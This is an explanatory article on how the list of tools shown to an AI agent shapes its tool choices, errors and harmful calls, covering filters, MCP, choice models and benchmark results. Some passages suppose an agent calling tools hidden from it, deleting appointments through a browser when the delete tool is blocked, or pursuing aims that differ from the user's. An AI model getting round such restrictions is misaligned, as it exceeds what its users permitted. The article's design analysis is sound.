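# How the set of tools shown to an AI agent affects its choices and errors

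## How an AI agent comes to see a list of tools

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that can take actions as well as write text. The programmer Simon Willison defines it as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, edits a file or sends a payment. Together the tools determine what Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the agent's action space, the set of things it can do. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has switched on a Drive tool, or has supplied login details and a browser or code-running tool. Stein argues that a tendency to misbehave comes from the underlying model, but that the available tools determine whether it leads to a harmful act.

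In a small system, a developer decides once which tools the agent gets. In a system with hundreds or thousands of tools, software may choose a shortlist for each request, or the agent may search for tools itself. The choice of which tools to show affects how often the agent picks the wrong one, whether it can reach the one it needs, and how often it can do something harmful. Improving one of these outcomes does not always improve the others.

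### What the model reads before it chooses

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes a loop between the model and the application around it. The application sends the model the user's message and a set of tool definitions. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The application, never the model, runs the function and sends the result back with the rest of the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or gives its final answer. It never sees the code behind a tool, only its definition and, after a call, its result.

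A tool definition consists mainly of a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which formally lists the inputs and their types. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the example of `get_weather`, which has a one-sentence description about getting the current weather in a given location. Its schema requires a location and accepts a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit if included. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each, covering when to use the tool and when not to.

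The provider's software inserts these definitions into the system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the model's input. Anthropic's template first tells the model that it has access to a set of tools, then gives formatting rules, the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions, in that order. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar arrangement and adds that definitions take up some of the model's limited input space and cost money like any other text. Adding a tool, removing one or rewriting a description therefore changes the text the model reads, which can change its choice even when the request stays the same.

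### One request from start to finish

Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) use a small example in *ToolChoiceConfusion* to show the whole path. A user types, "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM."

The system behind the agent has a registry of all its tools, whether or not the agent sees them. In Suresh Babu and Iyer's test system, the registry holds 100 artificial tools for calendars, email and files, along with unrelated ones for areas such as payments and customer support. The calendar tools include `search_events`, `read_event`, `check_availability`, `create_event`, `update_event` and `delete_event`.

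A filter is anything that narrows the tool registry to a shorter list before the agent chooses. If a filter lets through only six calendar tools, those six are the visible set, meaning the tools whose definitions the agent can see when it chooses.

The agent must now choose a tool. It has the date, the new time and a description of the appointment, but not the event's identifier, an internal calendar code that `update_event` requires. Of the six tools, only `search_events` turns a description into an identifier, so it is the needed tool for this step (benchmark papers call it the gold tool). The other five are distractors, visible tools that the step does not require. They are all about calendars, and the agent will need `update_event` a moment later, so it cannot choose correctly by subject alone.

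If all goes well, the agent requests `search_events` with "dentist" and tomorrow's date. The application runs the search and returns the identifier. On the second pass, the agent calls `update_event` with that identifier and the new time. The application updates the calendar, and the agent tells the user that the appointment is now at 4 PM.

An agent asked to move a dentist appointment can also choose the wrong tool. If it calls `create_event` at the first step, the user ends up with two appointments. If it deletes the old entry and writes a new one, the calendar may show the right time but lose the notes attached to the original. Both are wrong-tool calls, meaning that the agent called a tool other than the one the step requires. Researchers usually count these errors by comparing the agent's calls with a single intended sequence. Suresh Babu and Iyer acknowledge that this can penalise a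 different sequence that would also have worked.

A failure can also start before the agent chooses, if the filter has held back the needed tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three questions: whether the system presented the right tool, whether the model chose it, and whether the call then worked. The first question measures coverage, the share of cases in which the needed tool is visible. The second measures selection accuracy, the share of those cases in which the agent picks it. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases in which the agent picks correctly. If coverage is 90% and selection accuracy is 95%, the agent picks correctly in 85.5% of cases, and better judgement could raise that to at most 90%.

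### Common filters

The simplest filter is a hand-picked list that stays the same for every request. For example, a developer building a calendar assistant might include the calendar tools and leave out the payment tools. Such a list is predictable and easy to check. OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, but it calls this a soft suggestion and tells developers to test different numbers.

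Another approach ranks the registry by how well each tool matches the request and keeps the top few. Keyword search compares words. The dentist request shares no word with the names `search_events` and `update_event`, so a keyword filter would have to find its matches in the descriptions or the names of the inputs. Embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so "appointment" and "event" get similar numbers. Repantis and colleagues use both kinds of ranking. Neither accounts for the order in which tools must run. For example, `update_event` closely matches a request to move an appointment, but the agent can't use it until `search_events` has run.

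A filter can instead follow a rule based on the state of the task. The usual rule keeps a tool only if the agent already has every input the tool requires. In the example, this removes `update_event` at the first step and restores it once the agent knows the identifier. A stricter version by Suresh Babu and Iyer also checks whether a tool's effect lies on the shortest route to the goal, which leaves only `search_events` on the list at first. Such rules need someone to write down what each tool requires and produces, and they need a reliable record of what the agent already knows.

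Finally, the agent can search for tools itself. With Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the model starts with a search function and perhaps a few tools in constant use, while the other definitions stay out of its input. When it needs another tool, it writes a query in ordinary words or as a text pattern. By default, the search adds the definitions of up to five matching tools to the conversation, and the model picks from those. The search can cover up to 10,000 held-back tools, but it works only if the model searches when it lacks a tool and describes that tool well enough to find it.

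### The Model Context Protocol and the growth of registries

None of this mattered much while agents had a few tools that their own developers had written. Each new data source needed its own custom software to connect it to a model. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a common standard to replace those connectors, the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. As Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains, the owner of a service can build an MCP server, a program that offers the service's functions in a standard form, and any application that follows the standard can connect to it. The application requests the server's list of tools, receives their definitions and can then start calling them. An agent connected to a calendar, a chat service and a code repository gets every tool that the three servers offer, including many that its task doesn't require.

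Stein found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, or about nine tools per server. Over the same period, tools that modify something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which count installations rather than calls by agents, and could match download figures to only about a fifth of the servers. By February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of being written with help from AI coding agents.

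Growth has continued since. The project's July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Tools from many authors also bring confusions that a single developer would have avoided. For example, two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), advises applications to add a prefix to the names to tell them apart.

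### Hiding a tool and blocking it

A filter that leaves `delete_event` off the visible list hides the tool but does not necessarily prevent the model from deleting events. The model can still request a tool whose definition it cannot see, perhaps because the name appeared earlier in the conversation or in a document it read. The surrounding software determines whether that request runs. In OpenAI's sample code, the application compares the requested name with a set of known functions and raises an error if there is no match. If a developer removes `delete_event` from the model's input but leaves it in that set, the model can still call it.

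An enforced restriction is a rule in the software that rejects calls to tools outside the visible set. The Model Context Protocol specification treats listing and access separately. A server may limit its list to tools the caller has permission to use, but it must have proper access controls either way. Those controls concern the caller's permissions. If an application between the server and the model filters the list, the server has no record of which tools the model received and will carry out any call the caller is permitted to make. The application must therefore reject calls to the tools it filtered out.

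Commercial products offer hiding tools and blocking them as separate features. Anthropic's tool search hides definitions from the model, but the model can still call any hidden tool once a search finds it. OpenAI's "allowed tools" setting keeps all the definitions in the model's input but restricts which tools it can call. Developers use this setting to save money, because an unchanged list lets the provider reuse earlier processing.

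Even a properly enforced restriction covers only the tool it names. An agent with a web browser and the user's calendar password can delete an appointment by clicking on it, even if `delete_event` is unavailable. In Stein's Google Drive example, too, a browser or a code-running tool can replace the dedicated tool.

### How one filter can help and hurt

A hazardous tool, such as `delete_event`, is one whose misuse does serious or irreversible harm. Suppose a developer worried about lost appointments removes `delete_event` from the visible set and has the application reject any call to it. This only helps with the dentist request, because the agent has one fewer distractor and can no longer erase the appointment by calling that tool.

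Then the user writes, "Cancel my dentist appointment." The agent needs `delete_event` but cannot call it. This is over-blocking, the withholding of a tool that a task legitimately needs. The agent's best remaining option is abstention, which means declining to act or saying that it lacks a suitable tool. A less careful agent might use `update_event` to move the appointment to next year, a wrong-tool call it would have had no reason to make with the longer list. The developer has made one harmful action less likely, but has also blocked a legitimate task and may have added a new kind of error.

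The state-based rule has a different weakness. At the first step it hides both `update_event` and `delete_event`, because neither can run without the identifier. If `create_event` needs only a description, a date and a time, it stays on the list, and the agent could still create a duplicate appointment. Once the search returns the identifier, `delete_event` becomes available along with `update_event`, so the rule protects against deletion only at the first step.

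### Three benchmarks

Much of the research on tool choice draws on three public collections of test tasks.

- **BFCL**, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe, pairs requests with the function calls that should answer them. Its "simple" category has 400 entries and 370 distinct functions. BFCL often offers only a few candidate functions per request, so Repantis and colleagues pooled all 370 to create a longer list.
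- **ToolBench** contains tasks for real-world applications and more than 16,000 of their functions, which Repantis and colleagues group into 3,251 tools. Its reference solutions came from the model GPT-3.5 and include irrelevant tools, so *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) relied on three experts to mark the correct ones for the tasks it used.
- **MetaTool** has 199 tools and 21,127 user queries. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) lists four kinds of test in it: telling similar tools apart, choosing for a particular type of user, picking several tools at once, and recognising that no suitable tool is available.

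## What theory predicts when options are removed

Coverage times selection accuracy leaves out the cases in which an agent finishes the job without the needed tool, for example by searching the registry again or by getting the same result another way. If the recovery rate is the share of missing-tool cases in which this works, then

success = coverage × selection accuracy + (1 − coverage) × recovery rate

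### When a filter pays for itself

An agent that sees the whole registry has a coverage of 100%, so its success equals its selection accuracy. A filter should raise selection accuracy but may lower coverage. If the agent never recovers, the filter helps only when

coverage > unfiltered accuracy ÷ filtered accuracy

Suppose the agent succeeds 83% of the time with the whole registry and 95% of the time with a shortlist that contains the tool it needs. To do better than the whole registry, the filter must keep the needed tool in more than about 87% of cases (0.83 ÷ 0.95). If the agent still completes half of the tasks where the filter drops the needed tool, that threshold falls to about 73%.

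The 95% is made up, but the 83% is the share of tasks that Suresh Babu and Iyer's agents completed with all 100 tools visible. The 87% therefore also applies to whole tasks, and one miss can make a task fail. If misses are independent, a filter with 95% coverage at each step keeps the needed tool through all five steps of a task only 77% of the time (0.95^5). To reach 87% over five steps, it needs about 97% coverage at each. Real misses probably cluster, because the filter will miss a badly described tool every time a task needs it. Clustering leaves more tasks without any misses, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 77%.

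Repantis and colleagues measured both parts of the formula on the 370 BFCL functions. They forced Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick exactly one tool from the list, which ruled out recovery. With only the top-ranked tool listed, coverage was 65% and accuracy was necessarily 100%, for a success rate of 65%. With five tools listed, coverage was 84.2% and accuracy was 87.1%, for a success rate of 73.3%. The one-tool list would have needed coverage above 73.3% to do better.

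Most of the drop from 100% to 87.1% came from including harder requests, so it does not measure the harm done by the four extra distractors. The one-tool list covers only the easy requests, those for which the ranking put the right tool first. On those same requests, the model still chose correctly 94.9% of the time from five tools. The five-tool list also covers requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, and on these the model picked it only 60.9% of the time. Measured accuracy therefore depends partly on coverage, and a filter that reaches harder cases will look less accurate even if its extra distractors do little harm.

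The formula also treats a wrong choice as final, but an agent can often recover from one. In Suresh Babu and Iyer's test, the model Nova 2 Lite completed every task with all 100 tools visible, even though it averaged 1.1 wrong-tool calls per task. The formula also counts all failures equally, whether the agent declined the task or deleted the wrong file.

### A model of the choice itself

Predicting how selection accuracy changes with the list requires a model of how the agent chooses. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the standard one in 1959. Each option has a strength, and the chance of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options on the list. If each strength is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the option's score, this is the softmax rule. In *Probabilistic Choice Models*, the economist James Heckman (2023) derives the same rule from noisy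 judgement. The chooser adds a random error to each option's score and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow the softmax rule exactly.

Now put the needed tool on a list with *n* distractors, each scoring *g* below it. The rule reduces to

accuracy = 1 / (1 + n·e^(−g))

The harm from distractors grows in proportion to their number but shrinks exponentially as the gap g widens. Accuracy is about 0.60 with 99 distant distractors (g = 5) and about 0.65 with only four close ones (g = 2), because at these gaps one close distractor does as much harm as 20 distant ones.

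A realistic registry has both kinds:

| Distractors on the list | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95 distant and 4 close | 0.46 |
| 95 distant | 0.61 |
| 4 close | 0.65 |

A filter that ranks tools by relevance tends to remove the distant distractors and keep the close ones. In this example, it cuts the list from 100 tools to five and raises accuracy from 0.46 to 0.65. Removing only the four close distractors, which leaves 96 tools, produces most of that gain.

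Better tool descriptions can improve accuracy as much as a shorter list can. If a developer rewrites the needed tool's description so that the tool's lead over four close distractors grows from 2 to 3, accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.83. Removing two of the four distractors instead would raise it to 0.79.

All of these scores are invented, and nobody can directly measure the score an agent gives a tool. Language models do use a softmax, but they use it to pick the next fragment of text, after reading the whole list. The formula assumes that a tool's score stays the same when the other tools on the list change.

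### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

That assumption has a name. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds if the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. In Heckman's notation, for any options *x* and *y* in a larger set *B*,

Pr(x | {x, y}) / Pr(y | {x, y}) = Pr(x | B) / Pr(y | B)

If an agent picks `search_events` twice as often as `create_event` from a list of 100 tools, it should still do so when those are the only two listed. Filtering out a tool would then divide its share of the agent's picks among the remaining tools, in proportion to their existing shares.

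The softmax rule fails when some options are near-duplicates. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* uses the classic transport example, in which car and bus take equally long and travellers care only about time, so half should take each. If half the buses are red and half blue, and the model lists them as separate options, the softmax gives each of the three options a third, even though the buses differ only in colour. It would be more sensible to predict that the car keeps its half and the two buses split the other half. Marketing researchers have long seen something like this in shoppers. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, describe general agreement that a new product takes a disproportionate share from products similar to it.

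The same issue arises when two MCP servers offer nearly the same tool. Suppose an agent picks `search_events`, the correct tool, 60% of the time and `create_event` 40%, and a second server adds a copy of `create_event`. The softmax predicts that the correct choice drops to 43%. If the two copies instead split their old share, it stays at 60%, and the softmax overstates the harm. If the copy is of `search_events`, splitting would leave each version with 30%. Measured accuracy would then halve on a benchmark that accepts only one version, though the user gets the right result from either.

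Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested the rule in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* with nearly 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option on a list. The task was to label short texts, such as messages to a bank. They measured the odds of the right label against its strongest rival, added a third label, and measured again. Every kind of added label, even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds by more than the run-to-run noise, typically by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.7.

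When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 0.49. Like the sensible bus passengers, Jev mostly treated the two similar options as one, although the paraphrase took about a third of the wrong answer's former share rather than half.

Longer lists distorted the odds more. With 255 options, the odds typically shifted by a factor of more than two. Adding unrelated options lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%, while adding options drawn first from the same field lowered it by only 1.5 points. This suggests that even irrelevant options can reduce accuracy. The result is still consistent with the claim that close distractors do more harm, because every list already included the strongest competing option before the others were added.

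Labelling a text is much simpler than running an agent, and Jev is only one product, so its results may not carry over to agents. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small general-purpose language model that reads all the options in its prompt, as an agent reads its tools, and that model's odds shifted more than Jev's. The practical effect may still be small for designers, since adding one label that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in only 5% to 6% of the banking messages. The softmax is a reasonable guide to whether accuracy will rise or fall, but it can't be relied on for exact numbers with an untested list.

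### Bits-over-Random

Coverage alone makes long lists look good, since a list of everything always includes the needed tool. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this with a score called Bits-over-Random:

Bits-over-Random = log₂(observed success / chance success)

Success here means the list includes a suitable tool, whatever the agent then does. If only one tool is suitable, a random list of *K* tools from a registry of *N* includes it with probability *K/N*. Each bit represents a doubling of the probability of success relative to a random list of the same size.

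In a registry of 500 tools, a filter that shows three tools and includes the right one 80% of the time does so at about 133 times the chance rate of 0.6%, which gives a score of about 7.1 bits. A filter that shows 100 tools and always includes the right one does so at five times the chance rate of 20%, which gives about 2.3 bits. Doubling the list lowers the score by one bit unless coverage, the share of cases in which the list includes the right tool, improves. Once coverage exceeds 50%, it cannot double again, so every further doubling of the list lowers the score.

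The score is useful for spotting a filter that does no real filtering. It is less useful for choosing a list length, because it doesn't measure whether the agent succeeds. In the example, suppose the agent picks correctly 95% of the time from three tools and 85% of the time from 100. The short list then yields 76% success and the long one 85%, yet the short list scores almost five bits more. (Repantis and colleagues nonetheless got sensible shortlists from a policy trained on this score.)

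*The 99% Success Paradox* goes further and links low scores to agents' mistakes. In its example of 58 tools, four of which suit the task, a perfect filter scores 1.7 bits if it returns five tools, 0.28 if it returns 20 and zero if it returns all 58. But a full list scores zero by definition, however well the agent chooses from it. Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of Suresh Babu and Iyer's tasks from a full list of 100 tools. The evidence of harm in *The 99% Success Paradox* concerns documents. In samples of 50 questions, a model's accuracy on a sorting task fell by 10 to 16 percentage points when it was given 100 retrieved texts instead of ten.

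### Conformal prediction sets

A filter with a fixed list length shows five tools when the request is obvious and five when it is hopelessly vague. Conformal prediction lets the length vary and fixes the coverage instead. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common "split" version, which works like this for tools:

1. The developer collects past requests with known answers, say 99 of them, that played no part in building the ranking model.
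2. For each request, the ranking model gives every tool a confidence between 0 and 1. The calibration score is 1 minus its confidence in the needed tool, so a high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. The developer sorts the 99 scores. For 90% coverage the threshold is the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. For a new request, the filter shows every tool whose own score is 0.92 or less, in other words every tool with a confidence of at least 0.08.

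The needed tool will then be on the list at least 90% of the time. This is because, if the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs, and 90 of those positions are at or below the threshold. The 90% guarantee holds even if the ranking model is poor, though a poor model produces long lists.

The method guarantees coverage on average. A calendar assistant could include the right tool for 97% of common requests and only 62% of rare ones, and if rare requests make up a fifth of the total, average coverage is still 90%. That average would offer little reassurance if the rare requests were the dangerous ones. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual request without further assumptions about the data, and that applied papers sometimes present the average as a guarantee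 for individual cases.

The proof also assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Agents easily violate this assumption because their third request depends on what they did in the first two steps, and after an early mistake they may face a situation unlike anything in the calibration data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore warns that applying the method separately at each step guarantees nothing about the whole task. Other agents' answers can also reduce coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when a model saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer, although the question hadn't changed.

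In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use one conformal threshold to cover all the steps of a task. Their robot uses a language model to propose next actions, keeps those that pass the threshold, and asks a person if more than one is left. They score each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in any of the task's correct actions, then set the threshold from those scores. In the desired share of tasks, the robot's list then contains the correct action at every step. This method makes the lists longer, so the robot asks more questions.

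Ren and colleagues can turn coverage into a guarantee of task success because they assume that a person picks accurately from the list. A tool-using agent picks for itself, so it can choose the wrong tool even when the list contains the right one. After such an error, the later steps no longer resemble the calibration tasks, in which every earlier step was correct.

A cruder fix is to require higher coverage at each step. If coverage is 99% at each of five steps, it is at least 95% over all five, whether or not the misses are independent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) starts from this bound. The bound is too cautious when steps share inputs, because their errors then tend to occur together. It also holds only if coverage is 99% at every step, which again depends on exchangeability.

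### Small risks over many steps

Luce's rule never gives an option a probability of zero. A hazardous tool on the list always has some chance of a call, and long tasks give it many chances. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of a harmful call at each step, the chance of at least one over 100 independent steps is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If the tool is available at only the five steps that might need it, the same arithmetic gives about 1%. The real figure is probably higher, because the agent is already thinking about deleting something at those steps, so it is likely to have an above-average chance of deleting the wrong thing. Filtering tools can't prevent this error, because the agent has the right tool and gives it the wrong input.

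Harmful calls may also come in bursts, for instance after an agent misunderstands its instructions. The expected number of harmful calls in 100 steps is still 0.2, but they are concentrated in fewer tasks, so the tasks that do go wrong are more badly affected.

Removing a tool also prevents its legitimate uses. Suppose a calendar agent needs `delete_event` in 2% of its tasks and misuses it in 0.2%. If the agent can't recover without the tool, removing it blocks ten legitimate deletions for each wrongful one it prevents. Removal is worthwhile only if a wrongful deletion is more than ten times as bad as a failed cancellation. That is doubtful for a dentist appointment but easy to believe for a tool that could delete a company's only copy of its customer database. Requiring the user to confirm each deletion may be better than either removing the tool or leaving it unrestricted.

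### Agents with different aims

So far we have assumed that the agent shares the user's goals but sometimes makes mistakes. Economists have also studied agents that make no mistakes but have different goals. In Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), a principal leaves a decision to a better-informed agent. The principal cannot use payments to influence the agent and can only limit which actions are permitted. Under Holmström's conditions, the closer the two parties' goals are, the more freedom the principal should allow.

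Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), add that the principal doesn't know which projects the agent has to choose from. They prove that the best rule can forbid some projects that would benefit the principal. For example, an employee who books business trips may like expensive hotels. Banning a decent $400 room does harm on nights when no other room is available, but on other nights it makes the employee take a $200 room, and the savings can outweigh that harm. A designer who suspects that an agent's aims differ from the user's therefore has a reason to remove useful tools, even if the agent never confuses one tool with another.

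These proofs assume that the agent has stable preferences and always takes its favourite permitted option. Language-model agents fit this description poorly because their choices can change with the wording and length of the list of options. The proofs also assume that the agent cannot choose anything outside the permitted set, and only an enforced restriction comes close to ensuring that.

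## Experiments that vary the number and similarity of tools

Under the softmax rule, a few distractors that closely resemble the needed tool can lower accuracy as much as many dissimilar ones. Researchers have tested this by always listing the needed tool and varying the others, so a filter that omits the needed tool cannot explain any drop in accuracy.

### Long lists of unrelated tools

In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 858 requests from BFCL. They padded each list of tools with randomly chosen functions from the same benchmark until the definitions filled a set number of tokens, the word fragments that models read. The shortest lists had 8,192 tokens (about 49 tools), and the two longest had 65,536 (417 tools) and 120,000 (741 tools). They also placed the needed tool 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way down the list. A call counted as correct only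 if it had the right function, the right inputs and a valid format.

Accuracy fell on the two longest lists for every model, except for GPT-4o on one of the three groups of requests. The table covers the group with the simplest requests. The first two columns of figures compare lists of different lengths, each with the needed tool 10% of the way down, and the last column compares different positions of that tool on the longest list.

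| Model | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy | Range across positions, 741 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 74–83% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% | 14–45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% | 28–71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% | 19–32% |
| BitAgent-8B | 92% | 12% | 12–57% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 81% | 9% | 8–18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 9% | 9–17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 2% | 2–40% |

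A ninth model, Mistral Large, fell from 94% to zero. With 741 tools it often stopped calling functions and tried to do the arithmetic in its reply. In one case it returned the name `prime_factors` instead of `get_prime_factors`. Invalid formatting was common among the models that did badly, while the better ones mostly wrote valid calls to the wrong function or with the wrong inputs. The largest losses in the table therefore come more from a general breakdown on long inputs than from confusion between tools.

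Changing only the needed tool's position in the list could more than double a model's accuracy. ToolACE-8B, BitAgent-8B and Llama 3.1 70B tended to do better when the tool came late in the list. Granite did worst when the tool was in the middle, a pattern researchers had already seen when models search long documents. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only nine points, but Kate and colleagues could afford to test it at just three positions and three lengths.

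All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures are out of date. They do explain why developers at the time worried so much about the length of the tool list.

### A few similar tools

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and similarity of tools separately. Its 400 requests depend on earlier conversations, such as a request to book "that flight". The study gave a Qwen2.5 model the needed tool alone, then with one distractor, then with four. One version used random distractors, and the other used the tools closest in meaning to the needed one.

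| Tools on the list | Selection accuracy, random distractors | Selection accuracy, similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% |

Four random distractor tools lowered the score by one point, while four similar ones lowered it by almost 25. This is the clearest support for the prediction that similar distractors cause most of the harm.

Adding the first similar distractor lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, and adding the next three lowered it by about eight more in total. The softmax rule would have predicted an accuracy of about 51% if all four had been as similar as the first. The actual loss was smaller, probably because Shen and colleagues added the most similar tools first. Some distractors may also have split a share of the choices between them, like the red and blue buses.

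Similar distractors also made the model worse at filling in inputs. Even when it picked the right tool, its score for inputs fell from 29.9 to 22.6 out of 100, a drop that a count of wrong-tool calls would not include.

The 25-point loss may overstate the problem, because the scoring counts only one tool as correct even if a close distractor would also have worked. The requests are also deliberately vague, which gives the model less information for telling similar tools apart.

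Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, found much smaller losses with clearer requests. They had language models invent requests related to 200 BFCL cases, along with tools to answer them. For example, if a question asked about the most points scored in a single basketball game, they added a tool for the most points in a career. An automatic check removed new tools that duplicated an original. The average list grew from 2.7 to 5.6 tools.

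All nine models lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, a difference of only two requests, while the much smaller Granite 3.1 8B fell from 94.5% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 91.5% to 89%. One agent, asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, called a function that returns the whole league table, although the list included one that looks up a single team. Choosing the wrong function caused 23% to 56% of the new failures, depending on the model. Many of the others came from giving the right function the wrong inputs.

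Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor did not add unrelated tools for comparison, so their result can't show that similarity caused the losses. A few requests that had failed also succeeded after the tools were added, which suggests that some of the change was due to chance.

### ToolMATH

A wrong tool call matters less if the agent still gets the right answer. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored the final answer rather than the tool calls. They converted worked solutions to mathematics problems into 12,369 small Python functions and kept 7,699 problems that models could solve with them.

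Each problem comes with three kinds of list: the needed tools only, the needed tools plus distractors, and distractors only. Choi and colleagues chose the distractors at five levels of similarity:

1. random tools from a different branch of mathematics
2. random tools from the whole collection
3. random tools from the same branch
4. tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the needed ones
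5. tools that share the most keywords with the needed ones, with ties broken by meaning

The researchers added 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors at each level. Each longer list contained all the shorter ones, so a difference in results between 5 and 50 distractors could not come from using an entirely different set.

The next table shows the main results, with five distractors at level 3. The last column lists the share of problems on which the model called any tool, in the same order as the three accuracy columns.

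| Model | Needed tools only | Needed tools plus distractors | Distractors only | Problems with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4%, 5%, 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 5%, 19%, 18% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 66%, 68%, 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86%, 86%, 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 89%, 76%, 69% |

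The three strongest models' scores barely dropped, even when every needed tool was removed. But GPT-5 solved about 96% of the problems without calling a tool, even when the list contained exactly the right ones. The list had little chance to affect it, so its score provides almost no evidence of how well it would choose from a crowded list when it had to use a tool.

The results for Claude 4.6 are more informative because it called tools on two-thirds of the problems. On those, its accuracy was 97.9% without distractors and 96.5% with them. This suggests that distractors reduced its accuracy slightly at most, although Claude decided when to use a tool, so the two figures cover somewhat different problems. When only distractors were available, it mostly stopped calling tools and worked out the answers itself. Llama 3 8B, the weakest model in the test, still called tools on 93% of the problems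 in that condition and got 8% right.

To measure the effect of similarity, Choi and colleagues took the problems a model had solved with only the needed tools, added distractors, and checked what share it still solved. For Qwen2.5-7B the share fell from 94% at level 1 to 87% at level 5. For GPT-4o-mini it stayed close to 90% at every level, and for Llama 3 8B it rose from 66% to 73%. Similarity may have done less harm here than in Mem2ActBench because in mathematics a similar function can often replace the intended one. The measure also ignores problems that a model solves only after the distractors are added, so ordinary variation between runs would lower it below 100% even if the distractors had no effect.

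The number of distractors made no consistent difference. On five-step problems with level 5 distractors, GPT-4o-mini scored 65% with five distractors and 68% with 50. Problem length mattered far more. With only the needed tools on the list, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88% on two-step problems to 60% on six-step ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that similar distractors make long problems even harder. That effect is hard to see for GPT-4o-mini because its accuracy on the longest problems fluctuates in steps of one-seventh, which suggests that the test included only seven problems of that length.

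Choi and colleagues also assembled a harder set of 329 problems with 362 human-written tools. Removing the needed tools hurt performance much more on this set. Distractor tests on problems like these would reveal more about strong models, because the models could not so easily solve the problems without the tools.

### Useful tools and placebo tools

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) tested whether adding a tool helps an agent. Bellam pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the experiment. Nine small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, read 500 software bug reports and had to name the functions that needed changing.

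The agents started with three basic tools, for searching text, reading files and listing folders. Bellam then added an embedding search and two tools that follow the connections between pieces of code. With all six tools, accuracy rose by about six to ten percentage points for seven of the nine models. For example, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 went from 11.4% to 21.4%, and it needed about eight steps per task instead of 15. The 32-billion version gained only 2.6 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 4 12B showed no measurable gain, but it submitted no answer in more than half of its attempts.

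Bellam tested whether the extra tools helped only by prompting the agents to explore more. In a placebo version, the three added tools kept their names, descriptions and output format but returned random functions from the same project. Most models then scored within about one point of their result with the basic tools, so the benefit came from the information the tools returned. Two small models scored 2.0 and 4.4 points lower with the placebo than without it.

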